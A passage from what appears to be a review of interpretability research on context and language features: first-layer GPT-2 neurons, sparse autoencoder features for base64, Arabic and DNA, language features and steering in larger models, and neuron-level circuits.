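Gibson found that this hardly matters for six of the layer's twelve heads. These heads spread their attention widely, and their attention depends only weakly on which tokens are present, so the denominator is an average over many tokens and stays fairly stable. If a head spread its attention evenly over 50 independent tokens, the denominator would typically fluctuate about a seventh as much as the factor for a single token. In an earlier post, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, Gibson estimated that the six heads' attention fades over roughly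 50 tokens.

One can therefore measure the denominators once, on an ordinary "calibration text", and treat them as constants. The six heads also favour similar distances, so a single set of position weights can serve for all of them. Their combined contribution to the input of neuron j then simplifies to

Σ_i pos_i · contribution(j, x_i)

Each token contributes a fixed number to each neuron, set by the model's weights. The neuron receives a weighted sum of these numbers, in which nearer tokens count for more and word order otherwise makes no difference. This resembles a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. Attention plays the same role in Nanda's account of is_python_code.

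### Finding neurons from the weights

Gibson looked for context-sensitive neurons by calculating the contribution of every token in the vocabulary, with "the" as the current token. He kept the neurons for which at least 20 tokens had a large contribution, which left more than 100. The paper's experiments took less than ten minutes in total on one graphics processor.

Neuron 704 responds to British and other Commonwealth English. Tokens such as "favour", "behaviour", "programme", "whilst", "London" and "NHS" push it towards firing, while tokens such as "favor", "color", "program", "mom", "gotten" and "Texas" push it away from firing. The neuron didn't fire on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for kinds of text that the researcher never showed the model.

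The token lists also show that the label is only approximate. "London" and "NHS" are evidence of a British subject, not of British spelling, so an American article about London hospitals might also activate the neuron. The French neuron had a similar problem with French names.

Neuron 300 has nearly the same token list but writes a vector in the opposite direction. Gibson suggested in the earlier post that the two neurons may cancel each other out to keep their total output from growing too large. If each starts firing at a different amount of evidence, they would form the kind of pair Nanda described for Python.

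This method doesn't rank texts from a dataset, so it avoids the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, but ranking tokens can mislead in a similar way. Neuron 1621 appeared to respond to war, with "1917" and "1943" among its top tokens. Gibson thought the neuron might combine a feature for war with the opposite of one for the twenty-first century, in which case the top tokens would show little about the many tokens in between.

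The labels for most of the other neurons came from the language model DeepSeek-R1, which was given only the token lists. Some labels fit the tokens loosely. For example, DeepSeek-R1 labelled neuron 1292 "Health and Nutrition" and judged it coherent, although the top tokens included "rivers", "Mountains" and "apartments". It also gave several neurons overlapping programming labels, which suggests that GPT-2 Small has no single code neuron in this layer.

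Gibson compared the simplified sum with the six heads' true contribution on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation was 0.9485, and the sum typically left about 14 percent of the variance unexplained. These figures cover only the six heads' contribution, and a neuron's activation also depends on the current token and the other heads. The approximation was worse for text with an unusual share of common words such as "the" and "of". On the Bible, it consistently underestimated the input to a neuron that tracks religious text. For computer code, calibrating on code should work better.

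### Why the method doesn't transfer to Pythia

GPT-2 adds a vector for position to the vector for each token. An attention score is then roughly a position part plus a content part, and the exponential in the softmax turns this sum into the product pos_i · content(x_i). Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which instead rotate parts of the vectors that a head compares by an angle that depends on position. For one rotated pair of dimensions, the score has the form

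A · cos(φ + ωd)

where A and φ depend on the two tokens, d is the distance between them and ω is the speed of rotation. Content and distance are now inside the same cosine, so the score no longer splits into two parts. A head could prefer one token to another at an even position and reverse the preference at an odd one. After a preliminary look at Pythia, Gibson couldn't rule this out.

Pythia may still collect evidence in much the same way. In dimensions that rotate slowly, distance makes little difference over a short stretch of text, so a head that relied on them could average broadly over the preceding tokens. But L3N669 is also harder to analyze because it isn't in the first layer. Earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens, so a fixed contribution for each word may no longer describe the neuron's input.

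## 2023 to 2026: Context features in sparse autoencoders

Searching neurons one at a time will miss a context, such as base64 text, that a model represents as a combination of many neurons. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues searched for such combinations by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They found features for base64, DNA sequences, Arabic script, and Hebrew script, none of which had its own neuron. Later studies found language features in much larger models, and work published in 2026 gave researchers new reasons to look at individual neurons as well.

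### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token, the activations of the 512 neurons form a vector x. The SAE approximates x as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder computes f, a list with one activation for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_d, by its activation and adds up the results to get x̂. The vectors b_e and b_d are learned offsets. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

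‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises the total activation, so at any token most features stay at zero. Every direction has length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.

The penalty also shrinks a feature's activations and sets weak ones to zero. Suppose x contains an amount a of one direction, and no other feature overlaps with it. The best activation f minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. A feature may therefore look more like an on-off switch than the signal inside the model is.

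Bricken's team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. Unlike sparse probing, an SAE needs no labelled text, so it can find features for kinds of text that no researcher has thought of. Its training also doesn't use the model's predictions, so a feature's effect on the logits is a separate check on its meaning.

### How one base64 feature became three

In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature, A/0/45, seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. With 4,096 features, three features covered base64 text between them, and with 16,384, many more did. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

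Of the three, A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters and A/1/2364 mainly on digits. Both raise the logits of largely the same base64 fragments, but the digit feature raises the logits of digits much less. This is because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turns an 8 followed by a 9 in a base64 string into the single token "89". A token that is just "8" therefore can't be followed by a digit, even when the string is random.

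The third feature, A/1/1544, at first seemed to fire on some strings and not others for no clear reason. The clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces make 24 bits, which base64 regroups as 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, the codes for I, C, A and g. The team decoded the feature's top examples and found that they contained readable ASCII text, while none of the top examples for the other two features did. The model had learned a distinction nobody had thought to look for, between base64 that encodes text and other base64.

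Splitting makes it hard to say how many base64 features the model has. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that models contain clusters of similar features and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. Larger dictionaries also contain many features that each represent one token in one context. Some dictionaries with 131,072 features or fewer had over a hundred for the word "the", such as "the" in mathematical writing. The sparsity penalty may be partly responsible, since one feature for "the in physics" can incur a smaller penalty than separate features for "the" and "physics". But the model may also need the combination, because it can then predict the nouns that follow "the" in physics more sharply than by adding the general effects of "the" and of physics. A large dictionary may therefore have no single feature for a context even where a small one does.

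### Testing the features

To test a feature against more than its top examples, the team gave each string s a score,

log [P(s | base64) / P(s)]

Here P(s | base64) is the probability of s if each character is drawn at random from the 64 with equal probability, and P(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of the tokens in s. A high score means s is much more likely as base64 than as ordinary text. The team wrote similar rules for the other three features and looked for matching features in a second transformer that differed only in its random initial weights.

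| Feature | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with the matching feature in the second model | What the most similar neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 (A/1/2357) | 0.38 | 0.85 | Base64, code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | A mixture of non-English languages |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | The same mixture of languages |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | Mostly text other than DNA |

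Bricken and colleagues attribute the low figure of 0.38 for base64 mostly to the rule. It gives hexadecimal strings high scores because all their characters also occur in base64, but the model has a separate feature for hexadecimal. The rule for DNA instead missed sequences with spaces in them, such as "TGG AGT", on which the DNA feature correctly fired.

The correlation of 0.85 is better evidence that the base64 feature isn't an accident of one training run. The median feature in the dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The closest neuron to the base64 feature had a correlation of only 0.18 with it and mainly raised the logits of other tokens, such as filename endings.

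An SAE might also find patterns in the text rather than in the model. To check for this, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new SAE's features responded to single tokens, and others to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code.

Arabic is the clearest case because a program can easily recognise its characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. This measures precision at the natural frequency of Arabic, which is a much harder test than telling French from eight other languages in equal amounts. Precision rises with the strength of the activation, from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when the activation is above 5.

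The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it did not fire on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. Removing the main feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic text.

Someone looking at neurons would have missed all this. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top twenty examples, and it had one Arabic example and eighteen English ones. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons.

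### Should languages have neurons of their own?

Bricken and colleagues say that languages are natural candidates for superposition because they are "essentially mutually exclusive". Gurnee and colleagues had expected the reverse, because French occurs together with so many other features.

These arguments are about different pairs of features sharing a neuron. French and Arabic seldom occur at the same token, so one neuron can respond to both with little interference. A neuron shared between French and "this is a question" would be ambiguous, because those two often occur together. A neuron that responds to several languages and nothing else would fit both arguments, and the neuron most similar to the Arabic feature comes close to doing this.

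A toy example from Bricken's team suggests another reason for mixing contexts. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text that never overlap, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the rest, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing contexts therefore lowers the loss even without superposition. The team concluded from this and from failed experiments that changes to a model's design, such as SoLU, could not make all its neurons monosemantic.

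This pressure should depend on the number of neurons. Even the smallest Pythia model, in which sparse probing found neurons for human languages, has 24 times as many neurons as the one-layer transformer. The frequency of a context probably matters too, since a neuron dedicated to something as rare as Arabic would almost never activate. Both models were trained on the Pile, so the dataset is unlikely to explain the difference.

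The methods are also biased towards different answers. A one-neuron probe always returns the best single neuron, even when a combination would be better. An SAE can return a single neuron, because a neuron is also a direction, but nothing in the method particularly favours that result. In a replication on another one-layer model, published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Nanda found that 4 percent of features were well explained by one neuron and another 4 percent by two to ten. The other 92 percent were spread widely across neurons. Bricken's team also picked the four features because simple rules could recognise them, so they may not be typical. Running both methods on the same model and the same languages would be a fairer comparison.

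### Language features in larger models

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied the entropy rule for language neurons to SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B, using 15 languages. A feature had to be active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples in one language, and no other language could reach half that language's rate. Of about two million features, 540 passed, mostly in the middle and late layers.

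Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found features for a language using only text in that language. They kept the features that were active in all of 100 sentences, then discarded those that were also active in all of 100 sequences of random tokens. The second step removed nearly all the remaining features, including those for punctuation and white space. In one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, usually fewer than five features per language remained.

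The two counts are closer than they look, because 540 features spread over 15 languages and the model's 16 layers is about two per language in each layer. Neither rule requires a feature to be active on most tokens. A feature that fires once in every sentence passes the second test, so some of these features may respond to common words or endings rather than to the language as a whole.

Both teams found that the features affect the model's output. Wong and colleagues removed the two strongest directions for a language from the residual stream, which raised the loss in that language and hardly changed it in the others. Andrylie and colleagues found that suppressing the features in Llama 3.2 1B caused damage more confined to the intended language than suppressing language neurons did. Counting active features also identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard language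 identification tool. Counting active neurons worked poorly in Llama, but in two of Google's Gemma 2 models it worked about as well as counting features.

English is again the exception, because removing its features had almost no effect in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in these models, so it can't be isolated with a few directions. The entropy rule had a similar problem with English neurons.

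SAE features can be polysemantic too. Andrylie and colleagues found a Turkish feature that also activated on verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese one that activated strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. They describe a Thai feature as being for the word "Thailand", but their selection rule requires activity on more than a tenth of Thai tokens, so that label can fit only the strongest activations. Automatic labels are usually based on pages of top examples and have the same weakness.

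### Steering with SAE features

According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), earlier work switched the output language of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by editing individual SAE features. One of these studies, *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), tested the features layer by layer, and the middle and late layers gave the best control.

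Wong and colleagues compared their features with other methods on translation from English, without telling the model which language to translate into. They multiplied the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. Averaged over three models, the SAE features scored 21.8. The difference between average states, the method that did best in *CLaS-Bench*, scored 20.5, and naming the language in the prompt scored 30.8. On questions about an English passage, the SAE features scored 19.4 and the difference between average states scored 18.9. Prompting scored only 10.8 because the prompted model almost always answered in English.

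The advantage over a plain difference between averages is small, so these results are weak evidence that an SAE is needed to control a model's language. They are better evidence that the features are real, because even a single feature gave good results. When Andrylie and colleagues steered more strongly with the features in Llama 3.2 1B, more of the texts contained the target language, but more of them were incoherent.

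*Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAEs steer models much better when labelled datasets, rather than a language model's descriptions, determine what each feature means, though they still did not fully match prompting. Using labelled datasets brings SAE research closer to sparse probing.

### Features that stay active without tracking one kind of text

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that a feature can stay active through a long passage without being a context feature. They studied "dense" features, which are active on more than 10 percent of all tokens, in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions these features occupy and trained a new SAE, hardly any dense features appeared. The signal must therefore come from the model, and not from faults in SAE training, as many researchers had suspected.

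Some dense features track position in a sentence or paragraph. Others, mostly in the middle layers, fire on long stretches of text but change their meaning from one text to the next. These often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues tested this by pushing the model towards one member of a pair and asking another language model which member's examples the new text resembled. The judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear for the best pairs when the examples came from the same document, and 53 to 80 percent unclear when they came from other documents. The features may work like a register that holds whatever the current topic is, though the team couldn't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words. A context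 feature in the strict sense has to mean the same thing in every document, so confirming one requires comparing many documents.

### Does a "base64" feature fire on base64?

Searching for "base64" on Neuronpedia turns up features in several large models, but these could respond either to base64 strings or to text about base64. One feature in Gemma 2 27B, labelled "base64 encoding", raises the logits of "Sixty", "6", "encoder" and "encoded". These tokens fit a discussion of base64 better than a typical base64 string, so the feature probably responds to mentions of base64. Neuronpedia labels another feature, in Llama 3.1 8B, "references to base64 encoding".

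Two features in Gemma 3 27B have labels, written by language models, that refer to base64 strings themselves. However, the one that Neuronpedia labels "base64 and hex strings" mainly promotes line breaks and fragments of Russian words, and the tokens promoted by the one labelled "Base64 encoded strings" have no visible connection with base64 either. Promoted tokens are weaker evidence here than in a one-layer model, since later layers can transform a feature's output. Testing each feature on real base64 and on English sentences about base64 would show whether its label is accurate.

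### Language features in circuits

Researchers use circuit tracing to study how features combine to produce an answer. They often use cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that reproduce what MLPs compute and can follow a feature's effect across several layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found mostly language-specific features in the early and late layers and shared ones in the middle. The circuits for words such as "the" and "of" were an exception and stayed largely language-specific throughout. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the late features read the language from signals in the early layers, and that changing these late features can make the model answer in another language.

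Researchers had largely assumed that such circuits would be too diffuse to trace through neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in January 2026, tested this assumption on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units by their estimated effect, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their averages. They then measured

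faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and "empty" means that every unit is at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. About 200 neurons came close to this, which made the neuron circuits about as small and faithful as those built from SAE features. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

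Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons. They used the MLP's output, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons, and this alone made circuits about 100 times larger. They also estimated each unit's effect with a noisier method.

Unlike SAE features, neurons need no extra training and leave nothing out. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, replacing the neurons' activations with the output of the 4,096-feature SAE eliminated 21 percent of the MLP's reduction in loss. But the neurons in a small circuit may not be monosemantic. A neuron could do one job in agreement and an unrelated one in base64, and a test on agreement alone would not reveal the second.

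Arora and colleagues also looked for language neurons by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Earlier circuit tracing in Anthropic's Claude had found separate features for the language of the prompt, the meaning of the word and the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. The team found neurons for all three in Llama. No single neuron controlled the output language, but hundreds affected the answer differently in one language than in the others, with a large peak in the final layers.

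Six prompts per language are too few to show that any of these neurons stays active throughout a language or inactive elsewhere. The results do suggest that, in a model of this size, individual neurons are worth examining before training an SAE, although the language signal is likely to be spread over a group of them.
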